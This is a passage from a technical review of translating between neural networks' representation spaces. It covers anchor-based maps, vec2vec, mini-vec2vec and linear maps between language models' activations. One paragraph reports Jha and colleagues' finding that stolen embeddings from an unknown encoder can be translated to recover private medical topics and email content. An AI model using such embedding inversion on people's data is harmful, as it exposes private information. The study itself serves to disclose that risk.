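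Using the known pairs to guess more reduces how many are needed. Starting from five anchors, Yu and colleagues computed distance lists for 10,000 test images in two autoencoders, matched each image to the one with the most similar list in the other network, and fitted a linear map on all 10,000 guessed pairs. The sample reconstructions looked almost perfect, while maps fitted on the five anchors alone gave poor ones. Both networks had encoded the same 10,000 images, so every image had an exact counterpart. Maiorca reports that a related procedure for guessing additional anchors needs about a tenth as many known pairs. Finding the correspondence with no known pairs is harder. Lähner and Moeller tried using only class labels and failed, though methods for text embeddings have had more success.

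### Matching classes and matching individual images

Many of these tests score only a classifier's output, and Smith and colleagues showed that a linear map can succeed on them just by sending each class's cluster to the right place. Harder tasks give some idea of how much the anchors recover beyond the positions of the clusters. Moschella and colleagues trained classifiers on similarity lists from one vision transformer and gave them lists from a smaller one. The classifiers kept 92% of their score with 20 broad classes, 85% with 100 narrower classes, and 61% with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

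The lists cause some of this loss. Maiorca and colleagues fitted a rotation instead, and on a different set of encoders it kept 95% of the accuracy with the same 20 classes and 93% with the same 100.

A stricter test is to find the same input in the other network. Mean reciprocal rank scores each input 1 if its true counterpart is the closest match, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, then averages the scores. For 20,000 English words in two independently trained sets of word vectors, the result with 300 anchors was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, so the closest match was nearly always the word itself. For CIFAR-10 images in two vision transformers, the result with 500 anchors was only about 0.3. This is far above chance for so many images, so the lists contain more information than the class label, but often not enough to identify the image.

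Yu and colleagues measured both abilities on four vision models with different designs and training methods, using 500 anchors, or 1,000 for ImageNet. These models have no decoder that rebuilds the image, so they trained a small network on top of each to serve as one. One version learned to predict the class, and the other learned to tell every training image apart. For the second version, they compared the resulting vectors by angle:

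| Similarity | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, ImageNet | Rank score, CIFAR-100 | Rank score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Distance, class version | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Angle, image version | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

On CIFAR-100, the class version gave the best classification and the worst identification of individual images, as expected if it discards differences within a class. Cosine still gave the best classification on ImageNet. The accuracies are somewhat inflated because they include each model paired with itself. On a bird dataset for which Yu and colleagues report every pair, excluding these self-pairings lowers the average accuracy from 0.53 to 0.47 for cosine and from 0.60 to 0.54 for the class version.

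Maiorca concludes that this kind of alignment works when the training task forces networks to separate meaning from irrelevant variation, as he thinks classification does. This condition fits the results for pretrained encoders, though classification also produces the tight clusters that are easiest to align. The condition doesn't seem necessary for linear compatibility. Autoencoders have to preserve nearly everything in their input, yet linear maps between autoencoders of the same design lost almost none of the reconstruction quality.

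## Translating between text embeddings without paired examples

Every translator described so far needs at least a few inputs that both networks have processed, but some methods for text need none. They start from two collections of vectors, computed by different networks from different texts, and search for a map that makes one collection resemble the other.

### Word vectors in two languages

The approach began with word embeddings, which give each word a vector and place words used in similar contexts close together. As Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) recount in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) used 5,000 word pairs from a dictionary to fit a linear map between two languages' word vectors. To translate another word, they mapped its vector and looked up the nearest word in the other language. Multilayer networks did no better than the linear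 map. Later researchers improved the results by allowing only rotations.

Conneau and colleagues then learned the matrix without a dictionary. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish mapped vectors from those of the target language, and adjusted the matrix to make the discriminator fail. A small correction at each step kept the matrix close to a rotation. Once the two sets of vectors roughly coincided, they used frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours as a makeshift dictionary for a Procrustes fit. From English to Spanish, the resulting map ranked a correct translation first for 81.7% of test words, compared with 81.4% for a rotation fitted on a real dictionary. From English to Russian, the figures were 44.0% without a real dictionary and 51.7% with one.

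They also aligned English with English. Two sets of vectors trained on the same corpus from different random seeds matched perfectly. Vectors trained on Wikipedia matched those trained on news articles less well, especially for rare words.

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried the method on more languages. For comparison, they also ran the Procrustes step on words with the same spelling in both languages. The table gives the percentage of English words whose top match was correct:

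| Target language | No pairs | Identically spelled words as pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |

The unpaired method also failed between English and Spanish when the two corpora came from different domains, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents, or when different algorithms produced the vectors. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (Marchisio, Duh and Koehn, 2020) likewise found that translation quality dropped rapidly when the corpora's domains differed.

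Søgaard and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in shape between the languages' embedding spaces. They found that the similarity of the two languages' nearest-neighbour graphs had a correlation of 0.89 with the method's success across eight language pairs. Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, found that the differences in shape are larger between more distantly related languages.

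But a failed search doesn't prove that no good map exists. There is a rotation that translates 43% of the Greek test words, and the unpaired method usually missed it. About one run in ten did much better on Greek, Finnish and Estonian, roughly matching the Turkish score.

### How shape alone can identify a point

Suppose one space has clusters of texts about medicine, biology and football. The cosine similarity between the centres is 0.8 for medicine and biology, 0.4 for medicine and football, and 0.1 for biology and football. A second space has three unlabelled clusters, P, Q and R, with similarities of 0.4 for P and Q, 0.1 for P and R, and 0.8 for Q and R. Q and R are the most similar pair, so they must be medicine and biology, which leaves P as football. Q is closer to P than R is, so Q is medicine and R is biology.

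This works however the second space is rotated. It would fail if the three similarities were equal, because all six ways of matching the clusters would then fit equally well. More generally, the clouds must be irregular. If the vectors followed the same bell curve in every direction, the cloud would look the same after any rotation, so the right one couldn't be identified.

Matching the spread of the two clouds of embeddings isn't enough to align them. Even if every axis has a different variance, the variances don't determine the sign of each axis, so 300 axes leave $2^{300}$ possible combinations of signs. Conneau and colleagues tried matching the means and variances and then resolving the signs, but didn't succeed.

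VecMap, a later method for word vectors that Marchisio and colleagues describe, uses more detail. It lists each word's similarities to all the other words in its language, sorts the list from lowest to highest, and pairs words across the two languages whose sorted lists are most alike. Sorting lets VecMap compare the lists without knowing which similarity belongs to which word. VecMap then improves this first guess by repeatedly fitting a linear map and updating the pairs.

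### How vec2vec works

A text embedding is a single vector for a whole passage, and the network that computes it is called an encoder. Search systems use these vectors to find passages with similar meanings. Translating these vectors between encoders is harder than translating word vectors, because passages don't come from a fixed vocabulary and two collections of text may share no passages.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed vec2vec for this problem in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They trained it on a million embeddings from each of two encoders, with no passage embedded by both. The passages were 64 tokens long and came from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries with answers from Wikipedia.

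For each encoder $i$, vec2vec has an input adapter $A_i$, which maps embeddings into a shared latent space, and an output adapter $B_i$, which maps them back out. A network $T$, which both encoders share, sits between the adapters. The translator from encoder 1 to encoder 2 is

$$F_1=B_2\circ T\circ A_1,$$

so an embedding passes through $A_1$, then $T$, then $B_2$. The translator in the other direction is $F_2=B_1\circ T\circ A_2$. Training combines four losses:

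- The adversarial loss uses discriminators, as Conneau and colleagues did. Some compare translated embeddings with genuine ones, and others compare the two encoders' vectors in the latent space. The loss falls as the discriminators fail to tell them apart.
- The reconstruction loss requires an embedding to come back unchanged when it goes into the latent space and out through its own encoder's adapter.
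- The cycle-consistency loss requires $F_2(F_1(x))$ to be close to $x$, so that translating there and back has little effect.
- The vector-space preservation loss keeps the inner products between translated embeddings consistent with those in the target space.

The adversarial loss makes the clouds of embeddings overlap but doesn't ensure that each text is mapped to the right place. A translator could send medical texts to the region for football and football texts to the region for medicine, and the clouds might still overlap. Cycle consistency doesn't rule this out, because the return translator could undo the exchange. Penalizing changes in inner products discourages the exchange, because it would change which texts lie close to one another.

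The adapters and the shared network in vec2vec are all nonlinear, so its success shows that a translator can be found without paired examples, but not that a linear one is enough.

### Encoders with the same backbone and with different ones

The main tests used five encoders that produce embeddings with 768 coordinates. Developers built each encoder by taking a pretrained language model, called its backbone, and training it further to produce embeddings. GTR's backbone is T5, Granite's is RoBERTa, and GTE, E5 and Stella use BERT.

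Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of held-out passages and compared each result with 8,192 embeddings from the target encoder. Top-1 accuracy is the share of passages whose translated embedding was closest to its true counterpart. Mean rank is the counterpart's average position when the 8,192 embeddings are ordered by closeness, which would be about 4,096 by chance. One baseline left the vectors untranslated, and the other used optimal transport, which looks for the pairing of two sets of vectors with the smallest total mismatch. The optimal transport baseline had an easier task because it received both encoders' embeddings of the same passages.

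The table averages their results over the six directions of translation between encoders with the same backbone and the 14 between encoders with different ones:

| Backbones | Method | Cosine | Top-1 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | No translation | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Same | Optimal transport | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Same | vec2vec | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| Different | No translation | 0.01 | 0.00 | 4,134 |
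| Different | Optimal transport | 0.73 | 0.00 | 3,276 |
| Different | vec2vec | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.6 |

Translation is barely necessary between the three BERT encoders, because their raw vectors already identify the right passage almost every time. That would be very unlikely if the encoders had started from unrelated random weights. They probably started from the same BERT checkpoint and kept largely the same coordinates through further training. But Jha and colleagues list only the type of backbone, and an encoder trained to copy another's vectors could show the same pattern. In either case, these six results are not evidence about independently trained networks.

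When the two models have different backbones, their vectors are useless for finding the right passage without translation, but translating them with vec2vec gives a top-1 accuracy of 0.82 to 1.00.

Cosine similarity is a poor measure of translation quality. Optimal transport achieves an average cosine of 0.73 between different backbones but matches almost no passages correctly. This can happen because all of an encoder's embeddings point partly in the same direction. If the embeddings have length 1, a translator that ignored its input and always returned the direction of their mean would have an average cosine equal to the mean's length. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) estimates that the mean accounts for about 30% to 70% of an embedding's length.

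Training a translator between models with different backbones was also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs from different random starts reached a top-1 accuracy of 80% within a fixed number of training steps, compared with 14 of 15 for a pair with the same backbone. The results in the table come from the best of several runs. Jha and colleagues found that removing any one of the cycle-consistency loss, the preservation loss or the latent discriminators from the GTE-to-GTR translator reduced its accuracy from 0.91 to zero. They conclude that every component matters, but a failed run is weak evidence that the missing component was essential, because most runs between different backbones fail anyway.

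Two further tests applied the method to less similar encoders, Qwen and CLIP. Qwen has 4 billion parameters and embeddings with 2,560 coordinates. After 20 days of training, translation between Qwen and GTE found the right passage among 1,024 candidates 92% of the time in one direction and 88% in the other. For CLIP, an image-and-text model, top-1 accuracy was 72% from CLIP to Granite and 35% from Granite to CLIP, but almost zero between CLIP and either GTE or E5. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) studies how to align different kinds of data without paired examples.

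### Tweets and medical records

Jha and colleagues applied the same translators, trained only on Natural Questions, to other kinds of text. The table gives the average top-1 accuracy:

| Test texts | Candidates | Same backbone, no translation | Same backbone, vec2vec | Different backbones, vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Tweets | 800 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
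| Medical records | 8,192 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Without translation, accuracy between different backbones was almost zero on all three datasets. The tweet result is good, though the task is easier with only 800 candidates. On medical records, vec2vec's accuracy between different backbones ranged from 0.01 to 0.60. The average was 0.21, compared with about 0.0001 by chance, so part of the correspondence extends well beyond the training texts. Between the BERT encoders, vec2vec did worse on medical records than using the untranslated vectors. Its nonlinear map had evidently fitted the region around the training data and distorted the space outside it.

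Average cosine similarity between different backbones hardly fell on the medical records. For translations from Granite to GTE, for instance, it was 0.85, compared with 0.87 on Natural Questions, although top-1 accuracy dropped from 0.95 to 0.08.

Jha and colleagues also tested whether the translated vectors were usable, because someone who stole a database of embeddings from an unknown encoder might translate them into a familiar space and recover private information. They compared translated embeddings of medical records with the target encoder's embeddings of disease names. When the two encoders had different backbones, the ten closest names included a correct one for 20% of records on average, compared with 9% without translation and at least 76% with the target encoder's own embeddings of the records. Translated vectors identified the topics of tweets about as well as the target encoder's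 own embeddings did.

They also tried to reconstruct the text of 50 emails from their translated embeddings. For some pairs of encoders, a language model judged that up to 80% of the reconstructions leaked information about the original email. The standard was lenient because any leaked information counted.

### mini-vec2vec and nearly rigid maps

Dar replaced the nonlinear translator with a single matrix and the adversarial training with a direct search for matching clusters. The method, mini-vec2vec, starts with two sets of embeddings of different passages and proceeds as follows:

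1. Subtract each set's mean and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Divide each set into 20 clusters of nearby vectors and compute the centre of each cluster.
3. Compute the similarities between centres within each space, and match the centres so that the two tables of similarities agree as closely as possible.
4. Repeat the clustering and matching 30 times, and describe each passage by its similarity to all 600 matched centres.
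5. For each passage in the first set, find the 50 passages in the second with the most similar descriptions, and average their embeddings.
6. Use Procrustes to find the rotation that best maps the first set's embeddings onto these averages.

If $S^A$ and $S^B$ are the tables of similarities between centres, the third step looks for the ordering $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i,j}S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}.$$

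This is the medicine-and-football puzzle with 20 clusters. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible orderings, so Dar used an approximate search, ran it 30 times and kept the best result. Some of the matchings are still wrong, which is why the fourth step combines many of them. The descriptions in that step are relative representations that use the cluster centres as anchors.

The first rotation is rough, so mini-vec2vec refines it. It maps a sample of the first set, averages each mapped vector's 50 nearest neighbours in the second set, and fits a new rotation to those averages. It then averages the new rotation with the current matrix to get the next matrix, and repeats the process 50 to 100 times. Finally, it re-clusters both spaces into 500 clusters each and makes one more correction.

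The mean of two different rotations isn't itself a rotation. In a plane, for example, averaging a 10-degree turn to the left with a 10-degree turn to the right gives a map that shrinks everything by 1.5%. But the mean gets closer to a rotation as the successive rotations become more alike.

Dar tested the same five encoders on Natural Questions and compared his results with the published figures for vec2vec:

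| | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Nonlinear | Close to a rotation |
| Top-1, different backbones | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.00) | 0.98 (0.96 to 1.00) |
| Mean rank, different backbones | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Passages | 2 million | 60,000, including 8,192 for testing |
| Running time | 1 to 7 days on a GPU | Under 10 minutes on an ordinary processor |

The largest gains were between E5 and GTR, where accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.96 in one direction and from 0.84 to 0.98 in the other. From Stella to GTR, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.96. The difference in data is somewhat smaller than it looks, because vec2vec still reached an accuracy of 0.81 from GTE to GTR with only 50,000 GTE embeddings and a million from GTR. With 10,000 GTE embeddings, accuracy fell to 0.01.

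The optimal-transport baseline also compared similarities within each space, but it tried to match thousands of individual passages at once, and its results were little better than chance. Dar suggests that using a few stable landmarks makes the matching easier.

The method had trouble with one pair of encoders, GTR and GTE. With 20 clusters, it often settled on a worse map, so Dar used 30. Even then, it occasionally failed from GTR to GTE, with a top-1 accuracy of about 90% and a mean rank between 5 and 10. This is mild compared with the collapse of vec2vec or the word-vector method, but someone with no paired examples would not have these accuracy figures and might not notice the failure.

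The rotation recovers the target embeddings only roughly, despite its high top-1 accuracy. Between different backbones, the final cosine similarity was 0.49 to 0.60. These values can't be compared with vec2vec's, because Dar subtracted the means first. A vector with a cosine of 0.55 to its target accounts for at most $0.55^2$, or about 30%, of the target's squared length. That is enough to identify a passage because unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions usually have much lower similarities. Fitting a rotation on true pairs would show how much of the remaining error comes from the search and how much from real differences between the spaces.

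### What matching without pairs adds

The search for this map uses only the arrangement of vectors within each space, so the map's accuracy cannot come from fitting pairs, as it might with a map fitted on paired anchors. For about 98% of held-out passages, the mapped vector is closest to its own counterpart among 8,192 candidates. This would be practically impossible if the two arrangements were unrelated, so the correspondence must already be present in the geometry of the two spaces, and paired examples are a quick way to find it.

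This also answers part of Smith and colleagues' objection that a stitch can send each cluster wherever the labels require. A map close to a rotation has to move all the clusters together, and mini-vec2vec uses no labels. The tests also require the map to find individual passages, so putting each topic in the right region wouldn't be enough.

When encoders have different backbones, using one encoder's vectors unchanged in another's space fails, but a nearly rigid map between the spaces works. One would expect this if shared ancestry only removes the need to learn a translator. The five encoders are still related in one respect, since they all embed text for similar purposes. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same objective and kind of data.

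The evidence is limited because both studies drew their two sets of passages at random from the same dataset, so a topic common in one set was common in the other. If one set consisted of medical records and the other of legal contracts, many clusters would have no counterpart. The medical test by Jha and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because they changed the texts only after training. The failures with word vectors don't settle the question either, because changing the corpus also changed the vectors themselves, whereas a trained text encoder gives a passage the same embedding whatever else is in the collection.

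The search also needs tens of thousands of samples, far more than the few hundred anchors that a paired fit can use. The vectors summarize whole passages and come from encoders trained to place related texts close together. The middle layers of a language model produce a vector for every token and help predict the next one, so their geometry may be harder to match.

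## Linear maps between language models

A text encoder's final output is a vector, but a generative language model uses its activations to choose the next token. An activation translated from one model to another can therefore be tested by what the second model does with it. The easier test is whether the second model's output layer can decode the activation, and the harder one is whether its remaining layers can continue computing from it. A pair of models can pass the easier test and fail the harder one.

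In a transformer, each token has an activation vector, called the residual stream, that passes through a series of blocks, typically a few dozen. Each block adds its output to the vector. After the last block, the model rescales the vector and scores the possible next tokens with the output head, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary.

### Reading another model's last activation

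The theorem by Roeder and colleagues makes the last activation a natural place to look for a linear map, at least between models that share a vocabulary. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted affine maps between the last activations of models from different developers.

They began with five embedding models, including ones from OpenAI, Cohere and Google. For each dataset, they trained a linear classifier on the receiver's embeddings, fitted the map on the same training texts, and then tested the classifier on the sender's translated embeddings. On six of seven datasets, translation lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points for every pair except one, which lost 6. Some losses were larger on the seventh, MNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. The largest was a fall from 87.9% to 61.3%, but the same table lists that receiver's untranslated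 accuracy as 59.1%, so one of the figures may be wrong.

A map fitted on the task's own texts invites Smith and colleagues' objection about class clusters. Gorbett and Jana therefore also fitted maps on Wikipedia articles and film reviews, which have nothing to do with the tasks. The table gives the range of accuracies over three pairs of models:

| Dataset | Chance | Map from unrelated text | Same, plus 128 texts from the task | Receiver's own embeddings |
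|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (questions) | 17% | 58–66% | 81–87% | 95–97% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 7% | 54–80% | 94–97% | 99% |
| AG News (news articles) | 25% | 71–86% | 88–89% | 92–93% |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task. Maps learned from unrelated text preserve much of the accuracy, but on TREC they lose about a third of it. A single map evidently doesn't fit every region of the space equally well.

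They then studied language models that generate text. To fit a map, they ran the same 4,000 examples through both models and paired the activations token by token, which gave over a million anchors. The joined system runs all of the sender's blocks, applies the map to the last activation, and passes the result to the receiver's frozen output head, which produces the next token.

The first test used 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

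| Sender → receiver | Sender alone | Joined | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3-8B | 70 | 68 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3.2-1B | 70 | 69 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Gemma-3-270M | 70 | 68 | 22 |
| Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 48 | 70 |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.2-1B | 58 | 58 | 42 |
| Llama-3-8B → Gemma-3-270M | 58 | 49 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Llama-3-8B | 42 | 36 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 28 | 70 |

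Gorbett and Jana describe an asymmetry in which mapping a strong model into a weak one works better than the reverse. Most of it follows from the set-up, because the sender computes the answer and the receiver's output head only turns the final activation into a letter. The joined system should therefore score about as well as the sender. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68 or 69 through all three output heads, including that of Gemma-3-270M, which does no better than guessing on its own.

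The joined systems scored between 0 and 14 points below their senders. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. In a second experiment by Gorbett and Jana on the Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B pair, the joined systems scored 70 and 58, the same as their senders. The 10-point loss from Llama-3-8B to Qwen2.5-7B in the first experiment may therefore be mostly noise.

### Writing text through another model's output head

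Multiple choice is an easy test, because the translated activation only has to give the correct letter the highest score out of four. To write a paragraph, the receiver's head has to produce the right token out of tens of thousands at every step, and the sender has to continue from the tokens that head has already produced.

Gorbett and Jana tried this with 34 pairs of models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Two other language models scored the responses to 100 instructions from 1 to 10. These are some of the results, along with the share of tokens that line up when both models split the same text:

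| Sender → receiver | Matching tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3-8B | 93% | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-14B | 93% | 4.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo → Qwen2.5-14B | 67% | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → Mistral-Nemo | 67% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B → Gemma-3-27B | 23% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Llama-3-8B | 100% | 1.8 |

Large models scored 6.5 to 7.1 on their own, so even the best joined systems scored about a third lower. The joined systems still wrote coherent text. A human rater who didn't know which system wrote each response gave two of the good pairs an average of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for two large models on their own.

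Among the 23 pairs in which both models had at least 4 billion parameters, the share of matching tokens correlated with the score at 0.898. This is to be expected, because the identifiability theorem doesn't cover models with different tokenizers, and the mismatch also corrupts the anchors. Gorbett and Jana pair each token with the one in the other model that ends at the same character or, if there is none, with the first one that ends after it. If only one model splits "understanding" in two, this method pairs its "under" with the other's "understanding". At that point the first model still has to predict "standing", while the second has already processed the whole word. Some joined systems produced words broken by stray spaces, such as "C at s" for "Cats".

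The correlation is less precise than it looks, because the same few models appear in many of the pairs and the pairs fall into two groups. Nearly all the successful pairs match on at least 67% of tokens, and most of the failures match on less than 25%. Overlap isn't sufficient for success, since Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-14B have the same overlap in both directions but the map works in only one. Mistral-Nemo's vocabulary doesn't explain the failure, because Apertus-8B has almost the same vocabulary and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.9 through Apertus-8B's output head.

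Small senders failed even with a perfect tokenizer match. Gemma-3-270M scored 3.4 on its own but about 1.0 through the output heads of larger Gemma models, so its own ability can't explain the loss. The score dropped possibly because a small model's activations have fewer dimensions, so a linear map can fill only part of the receiver's space. Small errors in each step can also accumulate over a long response, which doesn't happen when the answer is one letter.

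### Five designs and 128 anchors

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) used far fewer anchors and a wider range of designs. They compared four transformers from four organisations with Mamba, a state-space model, which has no attention mechanism and compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size memory. All five models had 1 to 2 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 160 short texts in eight categories, such as questions, factual statements and emotional language, and averaged each model's final-layer activations over the tokens of each text.

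A least-squares map was fitted for each of the 20 ordered pairs of models on 128 texts and tested on the other 32, and this was repeated until every text had been in the test set. A translation counted as correct if the translated vector was closer to its true counterpart than to any of the other 31 candidates. Accuracies ranged from 0.70 to 0.97, compared with 0.031 by chance. These held-out results are impressive because the activations have 1,536 or 2,048 coordinates, and 128 texts are far too few to determine a full matrix. Recognising only a text's category can't explain the results, since each test set had about four texts per category and guessing among them would give an accuracy of roughly 0.25.

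Gabriel and colleagues got better results with one rotation per model. They reduced each model's activations to their 100 directions of greatest variance, then rotated the activations of all five models towards their common average, a technique called generalized Procrustes analysis. Mean accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.91, and from 0.85 to 0.93 on a second set of texts. A rotation has much less freedom to fit the peculiarities of 128 examples, which would explain why it did better here.

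Neighbour scores don't reliably predict how well a linear map will work. Mamba shared fewer nearest neighbours with the transformers than the transformers shared with one another, but the best of the 20 maps was between Mamba and SmolLM2, a transformer. As Gabriel and colleagues point out, Mamba's activations may just be rotated or scaled differently.

These tests don't show that the models process the texts in similar ways. The rotation method scored 0.99 on the input layer, before any block had run, because texts that contain the same words have similar average vectors there. Some of the success at the final layer may also come from shared words. A shared space fitted on ordinary prose identified the right text out of ten 90% of the time for commands and lists, but only 30% of the time for mathematical expressions.

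Gabriel and colleagues also hoped to use the shared space to predict which model would answer a question correctly. For Pythia-1.4B, a question's position seemed to predict success very well, but they noticed that the space only separated arithmetic questions, all of which the model failed, from factual ones, most of which it answered correctly. They found no task on which choosing among the five models beat always using the strongest one.

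### Inserting a whole activation

An output head applies one matrix multiplication to a translated activation. If the activation goes into a middle layer instead, all the later blocks have to process it.

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map from a layer two-thirds of the way through Pythia-160M to the corresponding layer of Pythia-410M. The two models share a tokenizer but have different widths. With Pythia-410M's activations scaled to length 1, the mean cosine similarity between translated and true activations was 0.97, and the map explained 88% of the variance.

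They then gave both models 396 questions that require combining several facts from a passage, inserted the translated activations into the larger model, and let its remaining blocks run. The table gives the share of responses that contained the right answer:

| Activations at the receiver's layer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Its own | 8.8% |
| Its own, plus a small translated vector | 9.3% |
| Translated, in place of its own | 0.3% |
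| Translated and rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Translated from a different question | 0.6% |
| Random, at the normal length | 0.0% |

The small improvement in the second row is within chance variation. A clear gain would have been surprising, because the receiver had already been given the full passage and the sender was a smaller model with little to add. Passing the sender's information as text didn't help either (8.3%).

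The failed replacements are more relevant to compatibility. Translated activations from the right question did no better than those from the wrong one, and both scored close to zero. Reinserting the receiving model's own activations through the same code changed nothing, so the code didn't cause the failure. The uncorrected translated vectors had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the receiving model's own, but correcting their length barely improved the results, so length wasn't the main problem.

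Zhang and Xin conclude that good alignment isn't enough to make an activation usable. A map that explains 88% of the variance may well lose information that the later blocks use, as in the earlier example of a receiver that depends on a low-variance coordinate. As with text embeddings, a high cosine similarity may also come mostly from a direction that all the activations share.

Part of Zhang and Xin's result could also have a technical cause. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that the first token in such models often has an unusually large activation, and that overwriting it ruined everything the model generated afterwards. Zhang and Xin replaced activations along the whole prompt, including at the first token.

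Cárdenas Piepereit instead overwrote only the last position of the short prompt "Answer:" and fixed the criteria for success before running the test. A small nonlinear network translated between the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5. In the three pairs without FLAN-T5, the receiver's own activation for a held-out question was the closest of 20 candidates to the translated activation 45% to 50% of the time. For FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads text in both directions, the result was at chance.

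The next test inserted the translated activation for a question into the receiver and compared the receiver's output with all 20 questions. From Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, the output was closest to the right question in 7 of 30 trials, and in none when the inserted activation came from a different question (corrected p = 0.047). Neither pair with Mistral-7B as the receiver had any successes.

Even the positive result is weak. The 30 trials used ten questions three times each, so they weren't fully independent, and the generated text was usually only related to the question. Given an activation for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle. The failures with Mistral-7B are hard to interpret because the experiment never inserted Mistral-7B's own activation for a question. A single native activation at that position might not have steered the output either, in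 which case the translator didn't cause the failures. Since the translator was nonlinear, neither outcome provides much evidence about linear maps.

### Translating the direction of a word

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, had much more success translating the direction in a middle layer that makes a model more likely to produce a particular word. Such a direction is simpler than a whole activation.

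To find these directions, they used the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues (2026) had applied within single models. Add a small vector $\delta$ to an activation at some layer. The model's final activation then changes by approximately $J\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is a matrix that records how strongly each final coordinate responds to each coordinate at the chosen layer. If $u_t$ is the output head's row for word $t$, the word's score changes, apart from the final rescaling, by

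$$u_t\cdot(J\delta)=(J^\top u_t)\cdot\delta.$$

The vector $v_t=J^\top u_t$ is therefore the direction in which a small push of fixed length raises the word's score the most.

With two coordinates, for instance, let

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad u_t=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_t=J^\top u_t=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A push of $(0.1,\,0.2)$ raises this word's score by $0.1+0.4=0.5$. The second coordinate affects the score more than the first, even though the output head doesn't use it directly, because the blocks in between move it into the first coordinate.

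In a real model, $J$ depends on the text, and a change at one token also affects later tokens. Murphy and Brostow summed the effects at that position and later ones, then averaged the sums over 256 passages from Wikipedia. This gives each word one vector per layer, regardless of context.

They compared models from five families by different developers: Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3. They used as anchors only words that are a single token in all five tokenizers, which avoids the pairing problem in the experiments by Gorbett and Jana. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they fitted one rotation on the vectors of 6,000 words and used it to translate the vectors of 300 other words that shared no stem with the first 6,000.

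Each translated vector was tested by scaling it to the length of a typical activation and adding it to the receiver's activations in the middle of the network, with all later blocks running as usual. The intended word became the receiver's top choice among 2,500 candidates for 95.5% of the held-out words, compared with 98.2% for the receiver's own vectors.

A stricter measure looks at side effects. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow measured the changes for 2,499 other words and computed the rank correlation between the effects of the translated vector and those of the receiver's own vector:

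| Translator | Halfway through the network | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation, with each model's axes rescaled | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map (ridge regression) | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0.00 or below | 0.00 or below |

At both depths, the rotation achieves about 92% of the correlation that the best linear map does. Rescaling each model's axes by the spread of its own vectors closes most of the gap, so the models differ mainly by a rotation and some stretching.

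Similar training text may explain part of the models' compatibility, because words used in similar contexts end up with similar output vectors. The best linear map between the raw output heads, without any blocks in between, achieved a correlation of 0.68. The correlations halfway through the network are higher, at 0.78 and 0.85, so the blocks also contribute.

### From text to pictures

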